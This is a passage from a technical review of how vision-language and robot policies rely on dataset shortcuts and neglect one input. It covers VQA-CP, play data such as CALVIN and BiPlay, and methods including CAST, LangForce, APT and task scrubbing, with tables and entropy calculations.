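| SAN | 25.0% | 38.4% | 11.1% | 21.7% | 52.4% |
| SAN with both of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' terms | 33.3% | 56.7% | 15.2% | 26.0% | 52.3% |
| UpDn | 39.7% | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
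| UpDn with both terms | 41.2% | 65.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| Cadene and colleagues' base model | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12.8% | 43.2% | 63.1% |
| The same model with RUBi | 47.1% | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% | 61.2% |

RUBi's gain of almost nine points came entirely from yes/no and number questions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' terms raised UpDn's accuracy by 23 points on yes/no questions but lowered it by 11 points on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers.

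### Gains that did not come from the image

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) points out that improvements on VQA-CP's yes/no questions are suspicious. Because there are only two possible answers, a type of question whose answer is mostly "yes" in training mostly has the answer "no" in the test, so a model can score well by preferring whichever answer was rarer in training.

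To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the image and uses only the first few words of the question. It picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, better than every published method in their comparison. On the remaining questions it scored almost zero.

Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no separate validation set, so most teams chose their settings using test scores. To check that a method still worked on ordinary questions, they retrained it on VQA v2, where answers are more evenly distributed and leave little for the trick to exploit. Teney and colleagues recommend testing a single trained model on both kinds of data, using 8,000 held-out training questions for the ordinary test. They also recommend focusing on questions other than the yes/no and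 number types.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. The methods raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 48.2% (HINT) and 49.1% (SCR). When Shrestha and colleagues marked the irrelevant parts instead, accuracy was 48.0% and 49.2%. Randomly chosen parts worked just as well, as did a penalty that used no image parts and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data (48.9%).

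All these versions lowered accuracy on the training data from 84% to between 70% and 78%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods helped by making the model forget the training frequencies. Even when the correct parts were marked, only 30% of HINT's correct answers relied most on one of the three most relevant regions.

### Navigating without images or directions

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) applied single-input tests to agents that move through simulated buildings, a task closer to robotics. In one benchmark, Matterport Room-to-Room, an agent follows written directions through scans of real homes. The table shows success rates in homes not used in training, under two training methods. In the first, the agent always takes the correct step during training, whatever it predicted. In the second, it acts on its own predictions and so also learns from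 its mistakes.

| Inputs | Trained on correct steps only | Trained on its own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Images and directions | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Directions only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

All versions also received the previous action and a list of the available moves. These were enough for the agent to learn some habits of the recorded routes, such as not turning left immediately after turning right. With the first training method, the agent did best without images, but with the second it clearly benefited from both inputs. A strong single-input score can therefore depend on the training method as well as the dataset.

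A dataset can also be designed so that a model needs both the image and the question. IQUAD, a set of questions about simulated rooms, randomises the rooms to make answers hard to guess. In unfamiliar rooms, a model with both inputs answered 88.3% of questions correctly, while question-only and image-only models scored 41.7% and 43.5%, about chance. On another benchmark, EQA, the model with both inputs scored 64.0%, but a question-only model still scored 48.8%.

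Thomason and colleagues recommend that researchers report one result without images and another without language, since many papers remove only one. For a robot arm, removing the instruction is usually more informative, because a policy without a camera can hardly find the target object.

### Whether current models still rely on expectations

Models have improved since these studies, but many benchmark questions still do not require the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. Some questions can be answered from clues in their wording, and others need only general knowledge.

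In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without saying so in the prompts. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat leading multimodal models and radiologists on new questions.

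Part of this accuracy comes from guessing, because most of the questions are multiple-choice. Asadi and colleagues also cleaned three benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, about three-quarters of the total. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. Many of the removed questions may therefore require the image. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

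Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with other questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, they tested six open models on 540 images and their questions, taken from 21 public benchmarks. The models answered 40–69% of the questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it.

Showing a model an image that contradicts what it learned in training is a more direct test of what it does when it has both inputs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on altered versions of familiar pictures, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models gave the correct count for every unaltered picture but for only 17% of the altered ones, where 76% of their answers were the usual number. They could have answered from memory on the unaltered pictures, so their perfect scores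 there do not prove that they could count. However, removing the background raised accuracy on altered pictures by 21 points, which suggests that familiar surroundings had prompted the usual answer.

Models do better when they only have to recognise an object. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on images such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted only cases in which the model would have given the expected answer without the image. In 64–82% of these cases, the model's answer matched the image. This happened less often when the image was blurred or the model's expectation was stronger. Blur and noise also weakened the image's influence on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Current models usually use the image in this kind of test, but a strong expectation can still override it.

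### What carries over to robots

The table lists the closest equivalents in the two fields.

| | Visual question answering | Robot policies |
|---|---|---|
| Input that may be enough | question | camera image |
| Input that may go unused | image | instruction |
| Single-input baseline | question-only model | image-only policy |
| Balanced data | two images with different answers for each question | several tasks in each scene |
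| Test that changes the correlation | VQA-CP | swapped pairings of scene and task |

Neural networks have underused whichever input their training data made redundant, although the earlier robot experiments show that pretraining also affects the outcome. The VQA results are evidence against a general tendency for networks to rely more on images than on words.

Tests with swapped pairings can have the same weakness as VQA-CP. If a scene contains two bags and the test always requests the one that was not the target in that scene during training, a policy that has learned to avoid the usual target would pass without using the instruction. Testing the policy with both instructions would expose this, and adding a third object would make it less likely to choose correctly by chance.

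Shrestha and colleagues' control would also be useful in robotics. A team that trains a policy to attend to the object named in the instruction could train a second copy to attend to randomly chosen objects. If both improve equally, the gain did not come from directing attention to the named object. The control would be especially useful to some robotics teams that now use training objectives of the same form as the VQA penalties.

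In VQA, a penalty on predicting answers from the question may make the model lose some information about the question and give the wrong kind of answer. Penalizing a robot policy for predicting actions from the image is riskier, because the policy may lose visual information it needs to grasp anything. The penalty has to discourage the policy from inferring the task from the image without damaging its ability to locate objects.

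A VQA model gives one answer, but a robot acts over many steps, so balancing the scenes makes the instruction necessary mainly in the opening frames, before the robot's movement reveals the task. Robot success rates are also harder to interpret than VQA accuracy, because a policy can choose the right object and then drop it.

Balancing an existing robot dataset would take far more work than balancing a visual question answering dataset. Goyal and colleagues found about 479,000 second images among existing photographs. At DROID's rate of 76,000 demonstrations a year, recording as many new demonstrations would take more than six years. Re-splitting the data, as Agrawal and colleagues did, takes almost no work, but it requires scenes that already have several tasks. A team planning a new dataset could more easily divide the same number of demonstrations among more tasks in each scene.

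Finally, a policy can legitimately use some of what a scene reveals about the task. A robot cannot open a drawer in a kitchen that has none, and a policy should use that fact, just as a VQA model can reasonably expect a banana to be yellow when the picture is unclear. But bananas are yellow regardless of how the data was collected, whereas a carrot that always goes into the pot in a dataset may do so only because nobody recorded it going onto the plate.

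## Recording many tasks in the same scene

An operator can also record the carrot going onto the plate in the same kitchen, using the objects already on the counter. Researchers take this idea much further when they collect "play data". An operator controls the robot at one desk or table for a long time, doing whatever comes to mind, and annotators later describe short clips of the recording.

Play raises scene entropy because the operator does every task they think of at the same desk, except those the desk's current state makes impossible.

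Play has two further advantages over recording a list of tasks separately. Each action starts where the last one ended, so the recordings show the robot putting down a block and then going on to the drawer, the door or another block. Separate demonstrations lack these transitions, which may be why the policies in *ReSteer* did badly when the instruction changed partway through a task. The operator also keeps moving the objects, so the robot picks up the block from many places, and a policy can't succeed by repeating one movement. Drawers and doors stay where they are, however, so a policy could still memorise how to open them.

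### Lynch and Sermanet's simulated desk

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, trained a policy to follow sentences using play at a simulated desk. The desk has a sliding door, a drawer, a movable block and three buttons that control lights, with a bin beside it. Their method has four steps:

1. Operators steer the arm for about seven hours, handling everything within reach.
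2. A program cuts the recording into about 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds. It treats the last frame of each window as a goal image, so the window becomes a demonstration of how to reach that image.
3. Annotators watch 10,000 randomly chosen windows and answer the question "How do I go from start to finish?" A typical answer is "push the door to the right".
4. One network turns goal images into lists of 32 numbers, and another does the same for sentences. A single policy learns from both kinds of goal, but receives only sentences when tested.

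The unlabelled windows teach the policy how to produce a given result, and the labelled ones teach it which result a sentence describes.

Lynch and Sermanet emphasise that less than 1% of the data needs a label. They labelled about 0.1% of the windows, but the windows overlap so much that this figure makes the reduction in labelling look larger than it was. The 10,000 labelled clips total about four hours and, if chosen at random, would cover nearly half of the seven-hour recording. Labelling the whole recording once, without overlaps, would have taken only about 17,000 sentences.

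The table shows success rates on 18 tasks, tested one at a time and in chains of four. The chain figures are presumably the average share of tasks completed, because a policy that succeeds at 20% of single tasks would almost never finish four in a row.

| Training data | Goal given as | Single tasks | Chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted demonstrations | sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play, cut to the same length | sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
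| All play, without labels | goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| All play | sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| All play, pretrained language network | sentence | 74.1% | 61.8% |

The scripted data consist of 100 demonstrations of each of the 18 tasks, about 1.5 hours in total. Play data were much more effective even when Lynch and Sermanet cut them to that length. Higher scene entropy doesn't obviously explain the difference, because operators recorded the scripted demonstrations at the same desk, and with 18 equally common tasks, their scene entropy could be as high as 4.17 bits. The experiment therefore compares two ways of recording many tasks in one scene, and provides little evidence about the effect of having many tasks there. Lynch and Sermanet observed that policies trained on play moved smoothly from task to task and recovered from mistakes, while errors quickly built up in the policy trained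 on scripted demonstrations.

The comparison may also be less even than it looks, because the shortened play set appears to have kept all 10,000 labelled clips from the full seven hours, while the scripted set had 1,800 labelled demonstrations.

When the policies received exact object positions instead of images, training on the shortened and full play sets gave almost the same result (88.0% and 88.5%), while training on the scripted set gave 38.5%. The additional hours of play at the same desk therefore seem to have helped mainly with visual perception. The language part of the test was fairly easy, since 74% of the test instructions also appeared in training.

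### CALVIN and TacoPlay

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to four simulated desks. Each has a sliding door, a drawer, a button, a switch and three coloured blocks, but the desks differ in their colours, textures and the positions of the fixed parts. Three untrained people played for about six hours at each desk. Their only guideline was to "explore the environment without dropping objects from the table".

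All 34 of CALVIN's tasks are possible at every desk. If the tasks were equally common in every state, the scene entropy would be 5.09 bits. Many tasks differ only in the colour of the block, so the policy needs the instruction to choose between blocks. A program identifies completed tasks from changes in the simulator's state and labels them using more than 400 sentences from crowd workers.

Mees, Hermann and colleagues say they labelled 1% of the data. This is probably the ratio of the roughly 20,000 instructions to the 2.4 million timesteps. If each instruction describes a clip of one to two seconds, the labelled clips add up to 6 to 11 of the 24 hours.

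The first policy for CALVIN used Lynch and Sermanet's method. It succeeded in up to 53.9% of short tasks but did poorly on chains of five. These chains are a useful test of instruction following because many next tasks are usually possible after each one. However, a policy can fail because of a clumsy grasp as well as a wrong choice of task.

A year later, *Grounding Language with Visual Affordances over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Borja-Diaz and Burgard, 2022) raised the record on CALVIN from an average of 2.64 tasks completed in a row to 3.30. The method uses the moments in play data when the operator closes the gripper, which usually mark an object relevant to the task. From these moments, a network learns to locate the right place in the image for a given instruction. A conventional planner moves the arm there, and a learned policy then takes over. Because the system has to use the instruction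 to choose a location in the current image, it is harder for the policy to rely on a memorized movement.

A real robot trained with the same method learned more than 25 tasks from play data, with as little as 1% of the data labelled. The TacoPlay dataset comes from this work. If 25 tasks were equally common in one scene, the entropy of the task distribution in that scene would be 4.64 bits.

Mees, Borja-Diaz and Burgard also measured how much additional play data from one CALVIN desk helps. The version without a pretrained image network completed an average of 2.15 tasks in a row with a quarter of the data, 2.45 with half and 2.93 with all of it. Quadrupling the play at the same desk therefore added less than one task to the average chain.

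Some recent work omits CALVIN's unlabelled play. *Chain of World*, for example, trains only on the clips that have instructions, and so treats CALVIN as an ordinary labelled dataset with many tasks per scene.

### PlayFusion and Language Table

The ambiguity that makes instructions necessary in play data also makes the actions harder to learn. As Chen, Bahl and Pathak (2023) explain in *PlayFusion*, an operator in a given position might be pursuing any of several goals and could reach each in several ways. A policy that averages over these possibilities may move towards none of them. PlayFusion instead generates motion by diffusion. It also passes both the instruction and the motion through a limited set of internal codes meant to correspond to reusable skills.

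Chen, Bahl and Pathak assume that all the play used to train their model, PlayFusion, has instructions. In two CALVIN set-ups, PlayFusion succeeded in 45.2% and 58.7% of trials, while the best of three earlier methods reached 26.3% and 30.4%. On a real robot that moved objects such as a carrot or a plate, PlayFusion succeeded in 45%, 30% and 20% of trials in three kitchen settings, while the earlier methods reached at most 20%, 0% and 10%. All the methods learned from the same play, so these results show that the choice of model matters but don't show that play is better than scripted demonstrations.

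Language Table is much larger, and its collection was slightly less free because operators followed loose prompts. According to Lynch and colleagues, 11 people took turns on four real robots, and 2,701 hours of their recordings went into training. From these recordings, 64 annotators produced 298,782 labelled clips, or about 18 per ten-minute session. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that the resulting policy had a success rate of 93% on short instructions and 85% on long ones with live verbal feedback.

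The table compares these datasets. The entropies are calculated as if all the listed tasks were possible and equally common, so they are probably too high. The tests differ too much to rank the datasets by success rate.

| Data | Tasks in one scene | Entropy | Instructions | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and Sermanet's desk | 18 in the test | 4.2 bits | 10,000 for 7 hours | 68.6% of single tasks |
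| CALVIN | 34 | 5.1 bits | 20,000 for 24 hours | up to 53.9% of short tasks |
| TacoPlay | over 25 | 4.6 bits | as little as 1% labelled | one policy for over 25 tasks |
| Language Table | 56 ways to push one block to another | 5.8 bits | 298,782 for 2,701 hours | 93% of short instructions |

Language Table's high success rate probably owes a lot to its size and to its simple motions, since the robot only pushes blocks.

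### What play leaves out

People who are free to choose what to do in a scene still tend to do the obvious things. *Affordance Learning from Play for Sample-Efficient Policy Learning* (2022) observes that people who see a drawer tend to open it. The paper treats this tendency as an advantage, because it teaches the robot what objects are for. But it also makes some tasks more common than others. Suppose a desk allows 16 tasks, and four of them make up 80% of the clips. If the tasks within each group are equally common, the entropy of the task distribution is 3.04 bits, compared with 4 bits if all 16 were equally common. The instruction is still very informative, but 1,000 clips would contain only about 17 examples of each rare task.

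Tasks that depend on an earlier step are also rare, as Mees, Hermann and colleagues point out. An operator can put a block in the drawer only after opening the drawer and picking up the block. Prompts like those for Language Table, or software like DROID's that picks the next task at random, can correct some of this imbalance.

Having the robot play by itself may not correct this imbalance. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), a policy learns from human play without goals or instructions, then continues playing with little supervision. An image-only policy suits this use because the aim is to produce the range of things people do in a scene. But a policy that imitates the operators' habits will probably also favour the obvious actions, so it may add many more clips without increasing the share that show rare tasks.

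Another weakness is that a window cut at a fixed length can start halfway through one action and end halfway through the next. Lynch and Sermanet's labels include "do nothing", "slightly close your hand" and a single sentence that covers moving the door, dropping the object and turning it. They told annotators to describe only the main actions, which keeps the instructions natural but leaves some of the motion undescribed. Many windows also begin partway through a motion, when the task is already clear from the image, so the scene entropy of the whole desk overstates how much the instruction adds in an average window.

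CALVIN's program checks the simulator's state to avoid vague task boundaries. A real kitchen has no such record, and Language Table's annotators had to mark the boundaries by hand.

The most serious limit is the small number of places. Lynch and Sermanet used one simulated room with a fixed set of objects, and they left open whether play in many rooms would prepare a policy for a new one. CALVIN's hardest test examines this on a small scale by training a policy at three desks and testing it at the fourth.

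### Play in hundreds of scenes

BiPlay combines play with frequent changes of scene. Dasari, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *The Ingredients for Robotic Diffusion Transformers*, recorded it on ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed robot. They arranged a random set of objects, performed a series of tasks with them for 3.5 minutes, and then built another scene. They cut the recordings into 7,023 labelled clips, which cover more than 200 tasks in 326 scenes and total 9.7 hours.

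That is an average of about 22 five-second clips per scene. Dasari and colleagues do not report the number of tasks per scene, but the scene entropy would be about 4.4 bits if every clip in a typical scene showed a different task, and about 2.8 bits if the operator did each task three times.

The other datasets they trained on follow the usual practice. The original ALOHA data have 16 tasks in 15 scenes, another set has three tasks in three scenes, and each of the five sets recorded for particular tasks has one scene.

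Dasari and colleagues measured BiPlay's effect by training each policy with and without it. The most relevant test has two objects and two containers on the table, so a policy that ignored the instruction could complete the requested task at most a quarter of the time on average.

| Policy | Without BiPlay | With BiPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Dasari and colleagues' policy | 37.5% | 50% |
| ACT | 25% | 37.5% |
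| Diffusion Policy, U-Net version | 18.8% | 31.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 16 trials each, which would mean each of the three policies gained two successes. Together they would have gone from 13 successes in 48 trials to 19. That difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. A fourth policy failed every trial. BiPlay also added about a third more training data, so even a clear improvement would not show that the number of tasks per scene was responsible. On uncapping a pen, which doesn't require choosing between tasks, ACT fell from 70% to 40% when BiPlay was added.

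Not all later datasets have followed BiPlay's example. Fang and colleagues, who also wanted repeatable tasks, spent an average of about 26 hours on each task in their dataset for two-armed robots.

### What the π0.7 report isolates

*RoboFollow* cites Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model as a case where more diverse data and richer context led to stronger instruction following. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained this VLA on demonstrations from laboratories and homes, recordings of earlier policies (including failures), public robot datasets, videos of people and web data. During training, they often supplemented the instruction with the next sub-task, an image of the desired result, and ratings of the recording's speed, quality and mistakes.

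Ai and colleagues included two tests that asked the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In one, the robot had learned to put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the instruction asked for the reverse. In the other, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although every demonstration they had collected moved food from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests. But it differs from them in data, prompts and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

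Other experiments changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the ratings of speed, quality and mistakes | making espresso, building boxes, folding laundry | worse |
| Leave out recordings of earlier policies | the same tasks | worse |
| Add generated images of the desired result | unusual instructions, and microwave to fridge | better, and essential for the second |
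| Remove the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks, instead of a random 20% | short tasks without demonstrations, such as wiping headphones | much worse |

Only the experiment with generated images measured instruction following directly. A separate model with 14 billion parameters takes the instruction and generates a picture of the result, so in the microwave test much of the interpreting happened outside the policy.

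The last experiment is the best evidence that varied tasks help, because both versions lost the same amount of data. But it tested whether the robot could do something new, not whether it could choose between several tasks in a familiar scene. The varied recordings may also have come from more varied places. Ai and colleagues do not report how many tasks share a scene, so the experiment cannot show whether varied tasks help more when they are recorded in the same scene.

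The mistake ratings might also improve instruction following, because they mark moments when the robot performed the wrong sub-task. Without the ratings, those moments would be examples of actions that do not match the instruction. Ai and colleagues could test this by running the version without ratings on their reversed tasks.

### Dividing 1,000 demonstrations

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks per scene and more scenes. Suppose it can afford 1,000 demonstrations and wants five of each task in each scene. It can then record 200 combinations of scene and task. With S scenes and the same number of tasks in each, the scene entropy is

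H = log₂(200 / S),

so doubling the number of scenes always costs one bit.

| Scenes | Tasks per scene | Scene entropy | Requests a policy can match from the scene alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 50 | 4 | 2 bits | 25% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.32 bits | 5% |

The first few additional tasks make the most difference. Going from one task per scene to four reduces the share of demonstrations a policy can match without the instruction from 100% to 25%. Going from four to twenty reduces it only to 5%, and cuts the number of scenes from 50 to ten. For a laboratory that wants its policy both to need the instruction and to work in new kitchens, about 50 scenes with four tasks each seems a better starting point than either extreme.

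The laboratory could also record each task once per scene instead of five times. It could then record five tasks in each of 200 scenes, for an entropy of 2.32 bits, without giving up any scenes. BiPlay is closer to this design. Without repeats in the same scene, the policy would have to learn a reliable grasp from similar recordings in other scenes, which is feasible only if the same tasks recur across scenes.

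Scene entropy does not measure whether tasks recur across scenes. Fifty scenes with four tasks each have an entropy of 2 bits whether the dataset contains 200 tasks that each occur in one scene or 20 tasks that each occur in ten. In the first case, a policy could associate each instruction with one movement in one scene. In the second, the same instructions apply to different layouts, so the policy is more likely to learn to locate the objects they name.

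The tasks also need not be spread evenly across scenes. If the laboratory records 20 tasks in one scene and one task in each of 180 others, the average entropy is only 0.43 bits. The one varied scene might still improve the policy's behaviour in the others, as the third object did in Xing and colleagues' much smaller experiment.

Counting demonstrations also leaves out the time spent changing scenes. At about 35 seconds per demonstration, including the reset, as in Zhou and colleagues' timings, 1,000 demonstrations take just under ten hours. If each new scene takes ten minutes to prepare, the total is about 43 hours for 200 scenes, 18 for 50 and 11 for ten. Using ten scenes instead of 200 saves about 32 hours, enough to record more than 3,000 further demonstrations. If a new scene only requires swapping the objects on a table, which might take a minute, preparing 200 scenes adds little more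 than three hours.

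## Adding alternative tasks and changing the training objective

A laboratory may have thousands of recordings with one task per scene and no time to make more. It could use a program to add alternative tasks to those recordings, or leave them unchanged and train the policy with a different objective.

### Generating tasks that nobody recorded

*CAST* adds new instructions to a recorded scene along with actions to match. Its developers first applied it to robots that navigate buildings and paths. The method has five steps:

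1. A program cuts each recording into simple motions wherever the robot's heading changes sharply, and labels them "turn left", "adjust right", "go forward" and so on.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, writes instructions that describe the whole recording, then discards those that conflict with the labelled motions.
3. At each boundary between motions, Gemini proposes something else the robot could have done and names the simple motion it would require. Where the robot turned right towards a hallway, it might have turned left towards a door.
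4. A small policy, trained only to perform the simple motions, generates the next eight steps from the image at that point.
5. The final policy trains on the original recordings and on copies that switch to a new ending at one of the boundaries.

The small policy in step 4 could ignore its command, as the policies that CAST is meant to improve do. This is unlikely because the program derives the commands from the motion, so "turn left" always accompanies a left turn, whatever the scene.

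The developers justify the method with a lower bound on how much the instruction reveals about the action. Write m for the simple motion. Since the action determines m, the instruction reveals at least as much about the action as about m:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ H(m | v) − H(m | v, ℓ).

If every recording goes straight through a certain junction, the image determines the motion and the right side is 0. If CAST adds a left turn, a right turn and a stop, the right side rises to 2 bits, provided the four motions are equally common and each instruction calls for only one of them. Relabelling alone would leave it at 0, because the robot would still go straight in every recording.

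The bound does not depend on what the instructions mean. A made-up word for each motion would also give 2 bits, so the instructions' accuracy needs a separate check. Eleven people judged 440 of the navigation instructions and found about 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the alternatives correct. A typical error in the alternatives was an ending in which the robot would probably hit something.

The developers tested the navigation policy on 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen and a public park, with five trials each. CAST raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling that of the same model trained without the alternatives. Without them, the policy moved competently but largely ignored the instruction. It did well mainly where avoiding collisions was enough, such as moving between rows of chairs.

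For robot arms, CAST generated 500,000 alternative tasks from the 60,000 recordings in BridgeData V2, or about eight per recording. If the robot put corn in a pot and a plate was also in view, the alternative might be to put the corn on the plate. An existing policy that follows commands such as "move the corn to the plate" supplied the actions. The evaluation covered six tasks on a real WidowX arm, with ten trials each. Policies trained with and without CAST did about equally well when there were no distracting objects, but CAST doubled the success rate when there were. In those cases, the policy trained without CAST often wavered between two plausible actions, such as placing an object in the pot or on the cloth.

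CAST also trained its policy on 500,000 extra examples, generated by another policy that already followed commands. A better comparison would train the ordinary policy on the same number of generated actions for the original instructions. If CAST still did better, the alternative tasks would be the likely reason.

The new endings are short and have no images of what happens next. For BridgeData V2, each generated action is a single step. A policy can learn from it how to start moving the corn towards the plate, but no training image shows the corn halfway there under that instruction, so the policy has to finish the task using what it learned from other recordings. In navigation, success on six hallway tasks fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of the robot, because the robot often failed to return to its task after avoiding the person. The developers suggest that slow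 computation or the missing images could be responsible.

### Rewarding actions that identify the instruction

LangForce, the training method that Lian and colleagues propose, leaves the recordings unchanged. It rewards a policy for actions from which one could work out the instruction. By Bayes' rule, the following two quantities are equal:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log [p(ℓ | v, a) / p(ℓ | v)].

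The right side compares how well one could guess the sentence after seeing the action with how well one could guess it from the scene alone. In a scene with four equally common tasks, an action that identifies the task raises the probability of the right sentence from 1/4 to 1, which is worth 2 bits. Scenes with only one task motivate the objective, but in those scenes the probability is already 1 before the action, so the ideal objective gives zero reward whatever the robot does.

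Lian and colleagues' implementation differs from the formula. They add 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, to the input of a vision-language model in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In one arrangement, the queries come between the image and the instruction, so they depend on the image alone. In the other, they come after both. The action expert receives only the queries and learns to predict the action under each arrangement, but the robot uses only the second. An extra term in the training objective rewards the model for predicting the instruction better from the image and the queries than from the image alone.

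The queries in this extra term come from the first arrangement, so they can't contain any information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. The term also doesn't use the recorded action, and the subtracted part, the prediction from the image alone, has no effect on the gradient. The term therefore only trains the model to predict the instruction from the image. This differs from the quantity in the formula and resembles the shortcut that the method is supposed to discourage.

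The term may also help by preserving the model's ability to process language. Lian and colleagues found that their ordinary fine-tuned model could no longer produce coherent text, while the LangForce version still solved a math problem in words. Replacing the term with general language training would be one way to test this explanation.

Whatever the mechanism, average success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the new objective gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. Putting an eggplant in a basket improved most, from 54.2% to 79.2%, while putting a spoon on a towel and stacking blocks improved by only two to four points. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real arm moving four kinds of vegetable succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71.

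These scores do not distinguish better use of the instruction from better grasping. In SimplerEnv, each of the four tasks has its own objects, so the image is often enough to identify the task.

### Learning likely movements first

Two related methods split the policy into a part that proposes actions and a part that fits them to the instruction:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) × p(ℓ | v, a).

Suppose that in one scene 95% of the recordings put a carrot in a pot and 5% put it on a plate. The first factor favours the pot by 19 to 1. But the instruction "put the carrot on the plate" never accompanies a movement to the pot, so the second factor is zero for that movement and the product is higher for the plate. If no recording put the carrot on the plate, the first factor would be zero for the plate, and the product would be zero whatever the second factor was. A trained network might still generate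 a movement to the plate if it had learned similar movements in other scenes.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* builds this split into a system called BayesVLA. Before the robot touches anything, a pretrained model called AnyGrasp proposes possible grasps, and a second network picks the one that best fits the instruction. After contact, a diffusion model that learned movements from images alone takes over. The researchers freeze most of that model and add new layers for the instruction. They usually train the two stages on separate halves of the data so that the second stage can't repeat what the first learned.

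On a simulated pick-and-place test with familiar objects, BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 48% for π0.5. However, Xu and colleagues, who include several of the BayesVLA researchers, later reported 84% for π0.5 on the same benchmark. Most of the original gap may therefore have come from how the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 for the first comparison.

Xu and colleagues' own method, APT, applies the idea to ordinary VLAs. The action expert first learns from images and actions, with the vision-language model frozen and the instruction masked. The researchers then insert layers that can use the instruction, and they train the whole action expert. In the best version, they also fine-tune the vision-language model. The following table shows success rates on the pick-and-place benchmark for that version and for the same model without the first stage.

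| Test | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 88% | 98% |
| New objects | 56% | 84% |
| New containers | 66% | 92% |
| New objects and surroundings | 34% | 58% |

This comparison is better evidence than one with another team's model, because the architecture is the same. But the first stage adds 100,000 training steps. Unless the one-stage model was trained for longer to match, some of the gain could come from the extra training.

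Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the improvement, but the case for APT still rests on its results. After the first stage, the policy has the lowest loss it can reach without the instruction. Using the instruction would lower the loss further, so they argue that the second stage encourages the policy to use it. But by their upper bound, the loss can fall by at most ε, which they assume is small, and it can't fall at all in scenes with one task. The argument also applies equally to ordinary training, since a policy that has learned to ignore the instruction could lower its loss in the same way.

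### Hiding the task from the visual features

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* also states that an instruction can't add more information to a network's visual features than to the full image, but this is not true in general. If a robot always moves a carrot in one kitchen and always opens a drawer in another, the instruction adds nothing to the full image, which already shows which kitchen it is. But if the features leave out everything that distinguishes the kitchens, the instruction can add up to 1 bit about what to do. So a method can make language useful without new recordings by limiting what the policy learns from the image.

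Gerigk and colleagues do this with a method called task scrubbing. They attach a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the average of the policy's visual features. During training, the classifier gets better at this while the visual part of the policy changes to make it harder. The total loss is

action loss + w × classifier loss,

where the gradient of the second term changes sign before it reaches the visual part. This is the penalty that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used in visual question answering, with the roles of the image and the words reversed.

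The next table shows the effect of scrubbing in the viewpoint and background tests, where training paired each of two tasks with one visual cue. Each cell gives the rate without scrubbing, then with it, averaged over three training runs.

| Cue | Policy | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut, swapped pairings | Success, trained pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
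| Viewpoint | π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| Viewpoint | π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| Background | SmolVLA | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 98% → 95% |
| Background | π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| Background | π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

In the background test, both mats are always in view, so a policy that ignored its instruction would do the same thing for both requests with a given background. Its success rates on trained and swapped pairings could then add up to at most 100%. With scrubbing, the two rates add up to 181% for SmolVLA and 147% for π0, so both policies must use the instruction. For π0.5, they add up to 96%, and with swapped pairings it went to the requested mat and the cue's mat equally often, so scrubbing may have left it choosing almost at random. In the viewpoint test, scrubbing failed in one of π0.5's three training runs, and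 the resulting policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

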